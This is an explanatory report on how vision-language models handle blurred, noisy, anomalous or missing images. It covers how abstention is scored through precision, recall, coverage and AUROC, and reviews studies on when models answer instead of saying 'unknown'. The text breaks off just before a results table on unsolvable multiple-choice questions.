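# Whether vision-language models abstain on uncertain or anomalous images, and how following instructions leads them to answer anyway

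## What abstention means for a model that reads images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read signs and documents, interpret charts and comment on medical scans. Some images do not support an answer, for example because they are too blurred to make out or show something that fits none of the labels the user listed. The model can answer anyway, or it can abstain, which means declining to give the requested answer because the evidence does not support one. It might reply "unknown", for example.

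Researchers had studied this problem in ordinary image classifiers for years before VLMs appeared. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, applied two of the field's standard tests to VLMs. They found that newer and larger models did better than older ones but still tended to obey an instruction to classify when the image gave no basis for doing so. How much that finding means depends on how a VLM produces text and how one scores a refusal.

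### From pixels to words

In most current VLMs, a pretrained image encoder feeds a pretrained language model, which writes the response. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual convergence on this design.

Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual encoder, which cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder adds information about each patch's position in the image. Layers of a transformer, the type of network also used in language models, then adjust each vector using all the others. The resulting vectors are called "visual tokens". The encoder used in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. If the lettering on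 a street sign covers a few pixels, the sign shares a patch with the wall behind it.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works with vectors that represent pieces of text. A small network called the projector converts the visual tokens into the language model's format, and the converted tokens join the prompt's tokens in a single sequence. Some models instead use cross-attention, in which extra layers inside the language model retrieve information from the visual tokens as it generates text.

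Generation then proceeds one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If **v** stands for the visual tokens and t₁, t₂, … for the text so far, including the prompt, the model computes

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, **v**),

a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure is reserved for abstaining. "Unknown" is a word like "cat", and the model abstains only when the words of a refusal come out more probable than the words of an answer. Nor does a bad image leave a gap in the input. A photograph of static yields 576 visual tokens, exactly as many as a sharp photograph of a cat.

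Training heavily influences which words a model is likely to produce. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) describes the two usual stages. Pre-training on images and text aligns the two kinds of input and typically changes only the projector. Instruction tuning then changes the language model as well. Each example in this second stage consists of an image, a request and a good response, and training raises the probability of that response token by token. The model learns to follow the instructions in a prompt, including those about format. It would learn to decline only to the extent that the examples include responses that decline.

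### Four situations that call for caution

An ambiguous image is one that could reasonably get more than one label. Some images are ambiguous because they are damaged, such as a photograph of a cat with so much noise that the shape might be a dog. Others have unclear content, such as the galaxy images in Wang and Nalisnick's study, where human volunteers looking at the same picture disagreed about the galaxy's shape. The noisy photograph still has a right answer, though the noise hides it, while the galaxy may have no agreed answer.

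An anomalous image fits none of the categories in the prompt. A clear photograph of a zebra is anomalous if the prompt offers only "cat", "dog" and "truck", but not if it also offers "zebra". In one example, Wang and Nalisnick submitted a drawing of random lines with a request to classify a heart trace as normal or abnormal.

In other cases the image is clear and on topic but lacks the evidence needed to answer a particular question. Someone might photograph a parked car from the front and ask what is written on the back. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) builds a benchmark of such cases from unedited photographs and sorts the missing evidence into six kinds. A model can't identify these cases from the image alone, because the same photograph contains enough evidence to answer many other questions.

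Finally, there may be no image at all, because an upload failed or the user forgot to attach the file. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds unfounded details to an otherwise genuine task, such as an extra object in its description of a real photograph. In a mirage, the model responds as if it had received an image, and the rest of the conversation builds on that false premise.

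A good response looks different in each case. With an ambiguous image, a model might name two candidates. With an anomalous one, it can often say exactly what the picture shows and add that none of the listed options fits. If the image lacks the evidence needed to answer the question, the model should say what is missing, and if there is no image, it should ask the user to send it again. There is little reason to assume that a model good at one of these will be good at the rest.

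The categories also overlap in some cases. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), an earlier benchmark of multiple-choice questions, sorts unsolvable questions into those whose correct option is missing, those whose options are all irrelevant, and those unrelated to the image. A photograph is anomalous in the sense used here if its correct label is missing from the options or if all the options are irrelevant. A question unrelated to the image, such as one about an archaeological artefact paired with a picture of a cartoon character, is closer to a question without evidence.

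Spontaneous abstention is declining to answer when nothing in the prompt offers or suggests that option. A rejection prompt contains a line that allows the model to answer "unknown". He and Chen criticise earlier benchmarks for supplying an explicit "unanswerable" option, because such a test measures whether a model can judge answerability on request, not what it would do when a user simply asks the question. Both are worth measuring, but little can be inferred about one from a score on the other.

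### The tests inherited from image classifiers

A conventional image classifier has one output for each label in its training data. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, computes ten scores. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The ten probabilities always sum to 1, so even when a photograph shows a giraffe, which is not one of the classes, the classifier divides all the probability among those ten.

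Exponentiation also exaggerates small leads. A score of 5 for one label and 1 for each of the other nine gives the leading label a probability of 86%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

Such a classifier is built on the assumption that the images it receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. The paper's example of the assumption failing is a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but instead it labels the user's face as a dish. An input unlike the training data is called "out-of-distribution", or OOD.

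An input can differ from the training data in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the relation between an image x and its label y, P(y | x), stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that was trained on dogs sitting in front of grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which "dog" is still the correct label. Under concept shift, which many authors call semantic shift, the images include new classes. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs has no correct label for a fox.

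Researchers use the term "concept shift" in different ways. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a standard textbook, it means that the definitions of the labels change, as when Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks. Wang and Nalisnick use it for inputs with an entirely different set of labels, and this report does the same.

Researchers test each kind of shift differently. For covariate shift, Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and damaged them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and pixelation. They applied each at five levels of severity, making 75 versions of the test. For concept shift, researchers show a classifier images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel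 gave their CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of landscapes and interiors. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and with the practice of reusing existing datasets for it.

The two tests reward different behaviour. The best classifier still recognises a cat in a blurred image, and one that cannot should at least lower its confidence. A foreign image fits none of the classifier's labels, so the only good response is to reject it.

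### Why "out-of-distribution" fits VLMs badly

Both tests depend on someone knowing what was in the training data, which is rare for a model trained on much of the web.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined this in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and whose encoder many VLMs reuse. CLIP had done remarkably well on sketches, paintings and other drawn images, which earlier researchers had treated as unfamiliar to models trained on photographs. The team found that at least 7.9% of about 200 million images from LAION, a public web collection, were drawn images. That is 16 million images, and the share in ImageNet's training set is at least 0.4%. When the team trained CLIP only on natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on drawn images, which shows that much of its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar images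 had come from seeing similar ones in training.

That check was possible because LAION is public. Lin, Bai and colleagues point out in *OODBench* (2026) that most mainstream VLMs are closed or release only their parameters, so outsiders cannot inspect the training distribution. VLMs also have no fixed list of labels for a new object to fall outside, since they can answer with any word. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) notes that training also has several stages with different data, so an input can be foreign to one stage and familiar to another. For example, blurred photographs could be common in a model's pre-training data and almost absent from its instruction tuning. The model would then have seen many blurred photographs but never an example of someone declining to label one.

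One response is to redefine the term. Lin and colleagues count an object as OOD if it is peripheral to the scene or looks unlike its usual form, reasoning that models learn less about such objects in training. This may be a good way to find hard images, but it does not identify cases where a model should abstain, because the object is present and a model that declines to report it has failed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more useful change in research on CLIP, where an OOD image is now one that fits none of the class labels the user supplies.

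Wang and Nalisnick take the same approach and extend it to both tests. They assume that a VLM has very likely been trained on corrupted photographs and all sorts of objects. A corrupted photograph therefore becomes a test of visual ambiguity, and a foreign image becomes a test of whether the model notices that the prompt's categories do not apply. The images are the same as before, but the difficulty now comes from how the image relates to the request, which an evaluator can see without access to the training data.

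I think the recasting works better for anomalies than for ambiguity. We can check whether any of ten labels fits a zebra, but a corrupted photograph of a cat is ambiguous only if the corruption is severe enough. ImageNet-C records the severity but not the point at which a careful person would give up, so it doesn't establish when a model should have abstained. For these images, Wang and Nalisnick instead measure how often the model is right on the ones it does label.

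### Scoring a refusal

Suppose a model has to sort 100 images into ten categories. Sixty are clear and belong to one of the categories. The other 40 are anomalous, and the model should abstain on them. It abstains on 28 of those 40 and wrongly abstains on 4 of the clear ones. It labels the remaining 68 images, 51 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted, here 28 of 32, or 87.5%. Recall (or abstention recall) is the share of images calling for abstention on which the model abstained, here 28 of 40, or 70%. The 4 needless refusals are called over-abstention, and they lower precision but don't affect recall. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 78% here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is very low.

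Coverage is the share of all images that the model labels, here 68%. Selective accuracy is accuracy on only the images it labels, here 51 of 68, or 75%. The 12 anomalous images that the model labelled count as errors, because any label for them is wrong.

The comparison can also include two models whose behavior doesn't depend on whether an answer is warranted. One always answers and gets 54 of the 60 clear images right. The other always abstains.

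| Measure | Selective model | Always answers | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 87.5% | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| F1 | 78% | 0% | 57% |
| Coverage | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | 75% | 54% | undefined |

The model that always abstains has perfect recall, and even its F1 of 57% looks respectable. The model that always answers has perfect coverage and would also beat the selective model, 54 correct to 51, on an ordinary accuracy test of only the 60 clear images, because such a test counts refusals as mistakes. A model can also score 100% on selective accuracy by labeling one easy image correctly and refusing the other 99.

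Precision also depends on the share of images that are anomalous. If only 10 of the 100 images are anomalous and the selective model abstains at the same rates on each kind of image, it abstains rightly on 7 and wrongly on 6. Its precision drops from 87.5% to 54%.

Two further measures require a confidence level for each image, while the five above require only the decision to answer or abstain. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. But a model can be well calibrated and still give no hint about which answers to distrust. The model that always answers is right 54% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated on this batch if it gave every answer 54% confidence.

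AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that missing ability. The curve plots the share of images calling for abstention on which the model abstains against the share of clear images on which it abstains, as the threshold for abstaining moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image calling for abstention gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. If two anomalous images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clear ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the anomalous image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

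A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier assigned 91% confidence to random noise, yet its AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because it usually assigned real digits even higher confidence. Someone who set the threshold carefully could have used that classifier quite safely. A VLM that replies only with a label or "unknown" provides no confidence score to threshold, which is why Wang and Nalisnick rely on precision, recall and accuracy after rejection for their main comparisons.

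*Unsolvable Problem Detection* uses a measure that is harder to game, called "dual accuracy". It pairs each ordinary question with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model answers the ordinary one correctly and abstains on the other. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

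## Blurred, noisy and pixelated photographs

Wang and Nalisnick tested six models on damaged photographs: Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and four of Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 in 3B, 7B and 72B). The "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind the models of late 2026.

### The ImageNet-C experiment

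The photographs came from ImageNet classes that match one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, such as tabby, tiger, Persian and Siamese cats for "cat". Wang and Nalisnick found no match for "deer" or "horse", so those two labels appear in the prompt but are never correct. They drew 1,000 photographs at random and damaged them in four ways, at increasing levels. Gaussian noise changes each pixel by a random amount until the picture looks like static. Defocus blur imitates a badly focused lens, and pixelation replaces fine detail with coarse blocks. Pixmix blends the photograph with unrelated pictures such as fractals. The same 1,000 photographs appear at every level, so any fall in accuracy comes from the damage.

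The prompt tells the model that the image "belongs to one of the following 10 classes", lists them, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a label. A second run adds a rejection line telling the model to return "unknown" if it finds the image very ambiguous and cannot classify it confidently. Accuracy in both runs covers only images that received a proper label.

Without the rejection line, accuracy fell as noise increased. With it, the models rejected more images as noise increased, and their accuracy on the images they answered was much higher, in several cases nearly perfect. The pattern was the same for blur, pixelation and pixmix. The paper reports these results only as plotted curves, so the size of the gain for any one model is less clear than the overall pattern.

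Rejecting images at random would not have raised the models' accuracy on the images they kept, so they must have rejected mostly images that they would have mislabelled. Wang and Nalisnick conclude that the models are aware of the uncertainty internally and that the prompt "activates" this awareness. Their measurements of caption diversity (how much a model's repeated descriptions of one image differ) also support this conclusion. A more modest reading is that the models can tell clear pictures from unclear ones when the prompt makes that part of the task.

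One example is a photograph of a cat with heavy noise. Without the rejection line, Llama 3.2 labelled it "dog", and other older or smaller models answered "automobile" and "person", although "person" was not one of the listed classes. The larger models replied that none of the classes applied, even though nothing in the prompt had suggested that reply. With the rejection line, every model answered "unknown".

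The larger models did better here, but their reply was false, since "cat" was one of the ten options. They treated an ambiguous image as an anomalous one and contradicted the prompt, which stated that one of the ten labels was right. The smaller models accepted that statement and guessed. Guessing is reasonable if you're told that a picture shows one of ten things and you can't make it out, because the guess may be right and nobody has mentioned a penalty for errors. A wrong label under the standard prompt therefore doesn't show that the model failed to detect the noise, since it may have detected it and guessed anyway.

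Some benchmarks explicitly require a guess. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of heavily distorted images, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro sixteen categories and the instruction "If you're unsure, provide your best guess". Scores from such a test measure recognition but not whether the models would abstain if allowed to.

Some models rejected very noisy images even under the standard prompt, but they abstained on too few, and their accuracy on the images they did label still dropped significantly. Adding the rejection line made up much of the shortfall in abstentions.

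There is fairly little evidence that newer and larger models do better. In most comparisons among the six, the models differ in age, size and maker at once. Only the Qwen family allows separate comparisons, by size across three Qwen 2.5 models and by generation between the two 7B models. Even the size comparison is imperfect, because the 72B model ran in a compressed version.

The study has gone through three versions, and its emphasis has changed noticeably. Wang and Nalisnick's early workshop paper, *Vision language models can implicitly quantify aleatoric uncertainty*, had an optimistic main finding, that models identify ambiguous inputs effectively once the prompt instructs them to output "Unknown". (Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, for example from noise.) The May 2025 version added a warning that models follow instructions too strictly. The journal version, *Are Vision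 Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), keeps that warning. Its abstract repeats the 2025 findings under a new title and mentions no added models or changed results.

### Describing the image before answering

Wang and Nalisnick also varied how much the model writes before it gives a label. In the "direct" style, the model outputs only the label. In the "simple" style, which the main experiment used, it reasons step by step first. In the "caption and answer" style, it first describes the image, then chooses a label using both the description and the image.

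How often Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 rejected images depended on the prompt style. Under the direct style they rejected few images, and the rejection line barely improved their accuracy. They began to reject ambiguous images only when the prompt required a caption first. The Qwen 2.5 models and GPT-4o-mini rejected images under all three styles.

A likely explanation is that the caption becomes part of the input for the label. Once a model has written that the picture is grainy and indistinct, "unknown" is a natural continuation. A model that must label the image immediately has to get from the visual tokens to "unknown" without a caption. Wang and Nalisnick infer that Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 cannot reason "silently" about uncertainty. They add that the newer models might still use some implicit form of verbal reasoning.

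This also limits how far the main result applies to ordinary use. Someone who sorts thousands of photographs will often ask for only the label because it costs less, and for the two older models that removes most of the benefit of the rejection line.

### Confidence stated in words

A model that answers can still express doubt by stating its confidence. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They used 36 everyday questions and 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and damaged the images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five levels. In a separate counting test of 13 questions, the models had to give a range they were 95% sure contained the right number. The team checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

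On the everyday questions, every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy at every level of damage. Accuracy fell as the damage increased while confidence stayed fairly stable, and the gap widened more visibly on the tricky questions. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named an ear tag with 95% confidence. After moderate noise was added, it replied that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto from the original photograph, but under heavy blur it placed the scene at a lake in Italy with at least 60% confidence.

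The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly damaged, even though the prompt did not offer that option. It did ask for a confidence rating, which raises the subject of doubt. The models were more likely to recognise the damage and refuse when the image was blurred than when it was noisy. They sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, which is made of small coloured dots. They then treated the noise as part of the picture's content, so they had no reason to abstain.

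GPT-4 Vision refused more often than the others under blur and was also the best calibrated. Its better calibration is partly due to the scoring. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and confidence, so a model that refused its hardest images was not scored on the errors it would have made on them. In the counting test, with 208 queries per model, GPT-4 Vision refused only nine, Gemini two and Claude none. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges they gave contained the true count.

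Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, ran a similar test on two models of about two billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The test used 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and simulated six faults of phone pictures at three levels of severity. Both models performed well with most faults, including compression, motion blur and glare, but not with severe underexposure. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% on clean images to 22% on the darkest ones, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence on those images was 87%, and it stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM mostly gave no confidence figure. In a pilot of three prompt wordings, the best wording produced a usable figure in only one of five attempts.

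On clean images Qwen2-VL looked well calibrated, because it stated about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time. But its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49%. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own output tokens distinguished them much better, except on dark images. Ferdous notes that the stated confidence may have been nearly constant partly because the test used only one prompt template for Qwen2-VL. The four-option format forced an answer, so the study can't show whether either model would have refused.

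Models do predict that image damage will lower their accuracy when they are asked about it in general. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, showed models a few examples at each level of damage and asked what share of 100 such questions they would get right. Under blur, 24 of 25 open models predicted a fall in accuracy, and 23 predicted too large a fall. They often predicted zero, whereas their real accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were much more accurate. So models probably recognise that blur is harmful, but the confidence they report on individual images somehow stays flat.

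### What the damage does to the answer

When the evidence in a picture fades, the answer has to come from somewhere else, usually from what the model expects to see. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied this with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They compared the probability of the answer that the image supports with that of the expected one, and fitted the model

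log-odds(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c.

Here τ is the clarity of the image, defined as 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of width σ, and π is the strength of the expectation, meaning how strongly the model favors the expected answer when given no image. Both weights, a and b, were clearly positive in ten of eleven open models. These models therefore call an eagle a "parrot" more often when the image is blurred, and blur has much the same effect whether the expectation is weak or strong. Clarity also had a positive weight in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

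These are tendencies, and together the two terms explained only 3 to 10% of the variation on images not used in the fit. The test also compares two answers and doesn't include "unknown" as an option. The finding still helps explain why errors on damaged images can be hard to spot. An answer based on expectation is bound to be plausible, and a user who also can't make out the picture has no way to check it.

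However, relying on context sometimes works. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-5.2 described scientific figures with selected parts blurred. Its quality score was 91.6 on intact figures, 88.9 under one kind of blur and 81.7 under another. The paper attributes the difference to whether the context could still supply the missing information. A model that abstained on every blurred figure would have withheld many good descriptions.

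Severity labels can also be misleading. Vankadaru and DuTell found that some models remove most of the blur or noise in a large photograph by shrinking every image to 224 or 336 pixels a side before encoding it. On three such models, damage had a clear effect when applied after shrinking but almost none when applied to the full-size image.

Fauzan (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, simulated fog and murky water and measured visibility in metres, from 250 down to about 2. The five fog levels of ImageNet-C correspond to between 55 and 110 metres of visibility. At those levels, the tested models, which had two to five billion parameters, stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clean images, so a model that never abstains on that fog may have no need to. Gaussian noise did far more harm in Wang and Nalisnick's experiment. The harm at a given severity level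 therefore depends on the type of corruption, and a label such as "severity 5" is hard to interpret without an accuracy figure.

Fauzan also varied the wording of the abstention option. When the option named the reason for abstaining, abstentions rose in step with the loss of accuracy. When it was a generic "I don't know", one model's abstentions lagged behind its loss of accuracy. Wang and Nalisnick mention ambiguity in their rejection line but not noise or blur, so a more specific line might have worked even better on their smaller models.

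### Frontier models and lost details

The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one open Qwen model, on details too small to make out. Most of the services offering these models shrink large photographs before the model receives them, which can erase a distant car or a number plate much as pixelation would. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects, each with the added option "The image does not show enough detail to tell."

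They then cut the photographs into tiles, enlarged them and asked again. If a model was right with the tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, they assumed the detail had been lost in the whole photograph. The table shows how four models responded to the whole photograph in those cases. A confidence of 70 or more out of 100 counts as high.

| Model | Could not tell | Wrong, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
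|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four models abstained only about half the time, even though they were given the option. In the other half, the Claude models usually stated low confidence and the Gemini models never did. Stated confidence has therefore become useful in some models since Borszukovszki and colleagues tested their predecessors, but users can't assume it is useful in every model. These percentages are not abstention recall, because the selection excludes lost details that a model guessed correctly. The models also ran at a low reasoning level, and none was its maker's most powerful model.

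The same models did much better on printed codes of five random characters, almost never claiming to have read the text when it was far too small to read. Vohra and Xu suggest that the format explains much of the difference, since a multiple-choice question always supplies a plausible guess and a random code doesn't. Wang and Nalisnick's list of ten labels also supplies plausible guesses.

For 98% of the unreadable codes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently answered that the code was unreadable. Measuring their confidence without checking what they answered would make this look like severe overconfidence.

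In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models also differed in how they used an "Unknown" option when asked whether an object was present in a degraded image. Some rarely chose it, while others chose it often once the degradation was severe.

An undamaged picture can also be ambiguous. The duck-rabbit is a drawing that people can see as either animal. None of the models in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) recognised it as an illusion when asked for a general description, and small rotations shifted their preference between "duck" and "rabbit". Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older open model, and found that its image encoder registered both readings at once in 50 of 69 such pictures. The language model then settled on one of them. A test that offers only labels and "unknown" cannot credit a description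 that names both animals.

### What accuracy after rejection is worth

High selective accuracy may come with low coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels all 1,000 noisy photographs and gets 450 right. With a rejection line, it labels only 200 and gets 190 right. Its selective accuracy is 95%, but its coverage is 20%. The rejection line has prevented 540 errors but lost 260 correct answers.

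Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, the model scores 450 − 550k without the rejection line and 190 − 10k with it. Rejection is better if k is above about 0.48, which means an error does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For a single image, a model that is right with probability p should answer only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if k is 1 and 90% if k is 9.

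*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) traces the formal treatment of this trade-off to early theory by Chow and describes later work that plots a classifier's error rate against its coverage as the threshold for answering changes. A VLM without a confidence score gives only one point on such a curve, which makes models hard to rank. A second model might label 600 of the photographs and get 510 right. Its selective accuracy would be only 85%, but it would be the better choice unless an error does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

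Wang and Nalisnick plot rejection rates beside accuracy, showing that coverage falls as noise rises. They ran the prompts with and without the rejection line on the same photographs, so they could have measured over-abstention directly by counting the rejected photographs that the model labelled correctly without that line. The paper doesn't include this count. Near-perfect selective accuracy on the noisiest images therefore shows that the models can avoid errors, but not how many correct answers they lost by abstaining.

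How much is lost when a model abstains also depends on what happens next. Vohra and Xu simulated a system that sends the whole photograph first and switches to enlarged tiles only if the model abstains or states low confidence. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reached 82.9% accuracy, against 83.5% for tiling every photograph. Across the two Claude models, it used 62 to 70% of the image tokens that tiling everything would need. With the Gemini models, accuracy was 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than with tiling every photograph, because the system did not switch to tiles when a model was confident but wrong. Little is lost by abstaining in this setting, since the missing detail is still in the original file. If the original photograph is noisy, enlarging it would only enlarge the noise, and someone would have to take the picture again.

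## Images that fit none of the offered labels

With anomalous images, unlike damaged ones, an evaluator knows exactly when a model should abstain, so they can count justified and unnecessary refusals. For example, a photograph of a volcano fits none of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, however sharp it is.

### Ten labels and 3,000 photographs

Wang and Nalisnick used the ten CIFAR-10 labels again with 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 1,800 showing something from one of those classes and 1,200 showing something else. They prompted the models to check whether each image belonged to one of the ten classes, classify it if so, and otherwise label it "unknown". Every model had this option in every run, so the results measure how well the models sort images on request, not whether they abstain unprompted.

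Both groups of photographs come from the same dataset and look alike in style, so a model can't identify the anomalies by their general appearance and has to rely on what the photographs show.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.1% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 96.4% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.3% | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
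| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 97.4% | 96.9% |

Rejecting every image would give an F1 of 57%. All six models score well above that, and their high precision means that almost all their rejections were correct.

Llama 3.2 flags about 862 of the 1,200 anomalies and puts a false label on the other 338 or so. Qwen 2.5 72B, the larger model, flags about 1,183 and falsely labels about 17. Of the 1,800 valid images, Llama wrongly rejects about 8 and Qwen about 29. Qwen therefore gives about 321 fewer false labels than Llama but wrongly rejects about 21 more valid images.

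These results support the claim about newer and larger models better than those on damaged photographs did. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, recall rises from 78.2% at 3 billion parameters to 96.7% at 7 billion and 98.6% at 72 billion. The newer of the two 7B models has a recall 21 percentage points higher than the older one.

However, anomalies make up 40% of this test, and they would be much rarer in most real uses. Suppose a sorting service receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are anomalous. At the rates above, Qwen 72B would flag about 99 of the anomalies but also reject about 160 valid pictures, so its precision would fall to 38%. Llama would flag about 72 and reject about 43 valid ones, for a precision of 63%. Llama would then have the higher F1, 67% against 55%. Which model is preferable depends on whether a false label or a needless refusal does more harm.

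### Answering with only a label

Wang and Nalisnick repeated the test with the two other prompt styles from their experiment on damaged photographs. The table shows recall under each.

| Model | Reasoning first | Label only | Caption first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 71.8% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 75.7% | 21.5% | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78.2% | 54.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.7% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
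| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

When Qwen 2 had to output only a label, it flagged about 258 anomalies and put a false label on the other 942, even though the prompt told it to answer "unknown" if nothing fitted. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini did as well without written reasoning as with it. The smaller Qwen 2.5 models fall between Qwen 2 and these two models, so a newer generation alone doesn't remove the problem.

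Wang and Nalisnick take this as further evidence that Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 cannot judge uncertainty "silently". The precision figures suggest a partly different explanation. Under the label-only prompt, Qwen 2's needless refusals also fell, from about 34 to about 2. If the model had lost the ability to tell images that fit a label from those that don't, it should have made more mistakes of both kinds. Instead it output "unknown" much less often, and was nearly always right when it did. It may still have detected the mismatch in many of the other anomalies, but too weakly to change the label.

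When the image was captioned first, recall rose to about 90% for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 but fell slightly for Qwen 2.5 3B. Captioning therefore seems to help many weaker models, but it is not a dependable fix.

### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* covers a wider range of questions than a test with ten fixed labels. Its benchmark, MM-UPD, is based on MMBench, a popular set of multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone, then made 2,095 unsolvable questions in three ways and checked them by hand.

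The correct option was deleted from 820 questions, so a question about the weather in a rainy scene might offer only "sunny", "windy" and "snowy". Another 919 had all their options replaced with those of a different question, so the weather question might offer "father and daughter" and "mother and son". The remaining 356 kept their wording and options but were paired with an unrelated image.

The benchmark has three prompt settings:

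- The base setting gives no hint that the question might be unsolvable, so it measures spontaneous abstention.
- The option setting adds a choice such as "None of the above" and tells the model to reply directly with a letter.
- The instruction setting tells the model what to answer if every option is wrong.

The main score, dual accuracy, requires a model to succeed on both the ordinary and the unsolvable version of a question. The team also repeated each question with the options in rotated order, and the model had to succeed every time. In the base setting, a reply that names the deleted correct answer, such as "rainy", also counts as a rejection.

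The table gives dual accuracy in the base setting for some of the models.

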